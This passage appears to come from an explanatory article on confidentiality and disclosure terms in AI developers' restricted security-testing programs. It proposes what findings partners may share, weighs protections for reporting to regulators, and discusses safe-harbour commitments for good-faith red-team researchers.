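Those fears were reasonable, but they only partly explain the restriction. A partner worried about exposure needs Anthropic and the other partners to keep its findings secret, but it doesn't need a rule against revealing them itself. Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms already work this way, treating a customer's prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information. The broader restriction presumably came from the program agreements, which outsiders can't read.

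Anthropic had begun telling partners about the change the week before Rep. Josh Gottheimer's letter. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) presents the change as a response to the letter, but the public timeline doesn't show that the letter caused it. Earlier private pressure may have helped.

It is also unclear how strictly partners followed the old rule. American Banker reported that JPMorganChase could now formally share findings with smaller banks for the first time, but Quartz (2026) reported that such sharing was already happening. Perhaps some banks had permission, or passed on warnings without saying where they came from. The new terms still require partners to allow time for repairs and leave out details that attackers could use.

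### What should stay confidential

The dispute suggests judging each piece of information by how much it would help the recipient protect something, and how much it would help an attacker who also got hold of it:

| Information | Who should be free to receive it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Login details and a restricted model's location | People who manage access | Only while they need it |
| A working exploit for an unrepaired flaw | People who repair the flaw or test the repair | Immediately |
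| A warning that a product is at risk, with ways to reduce the danger | Anyone who uses the product | As soon as it helps them more than attackers |
| A report of a leak or a broken safety rule | Regulators | Immediately |
| Criticism of the model's safety or the program's controls | Anyone | Immediately, without instructions for an attack |

Confidentiality terms are hardest to write for warnings to users, because naming the vulnerable product tells attackers where to look. A partner can often reduce that risk by telling users to switch off a feature without explaining the flaw. Confidentiality for the flaw should also end on a fixed date, or the software's owner could keep it secret indefinitely instead of fixing it.

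Published terms give reports and criticism little protection. Both developers let customers disclose confidential information when the law requires it, but this doesn't cover voluntary reports to a regulator. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also prohibits either party from making any public statement about their relationship or the agreement without written permission. Taken literally, this rule would require a tester to get OpenAI's approval before complaining publicly about the controls on the tester's own Daybreak account. The artists who leaked Sora objected to a similar approval rule.

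Anthropic's vendor agreement prohibits public statements about the agreement without approval, but its commercial terms don't impose such a ban on customers. The ban is poorly suited to a vendor agreement because vendors that evaluate models may be the first outsiders to notice a safety problem.

US trade-secret law protects an individual who confidentially reports a suspected violation of law to a government official. It doesn't cover public criticism or reports of dangerous practices that break no law. A program could fill this gap by adding one sentence to its contract, stating that nothing in the agreement prevents a tester from warning people at risk, reporting to a regulator or criticising the program without revealing how to carry out an attack.

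### Protection for good-faith researchers

Researchers outside the program have no partner agreement to protect them, and may break a developer's terms by testing its safeguards. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic supports their right to publish flaws in its systems but asks them to wait for its written notice first, and the clause sets no deadline for that notice. Anthropic also promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other companies' services.

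*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers make two commitments to good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed accepted rules for testing and disclosure. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by having an independent body approve researchers or review appeals. The second commitment matters because a developer can end a project without suing, by closing the researcher's account.

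The government can offer researchers only partial legal protection. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main US hacking law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

A safe harbour for hazardous models would need tighter conditions than one for ordinary software, because even brief unauthorised access could produce a working exploit. It could require researchers to stop as soon as they confirm a weakness, report it within a day, hand over or delete any outputs, and tell nobody else how to get in. These terms would protect someone who guessed a restricted model's location, confirmed it with one harmless prompt and reported it the same day, but not the group that reportedly used Mythos Preview for at least two weeks, even if the websites it made were harmless.

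An intruder who gets caught could still pretend to be a researcher. The developer could prevent this by protecting only people who report their access before it contacts them about it. This would also give curious outsiders a reason to come forward early.
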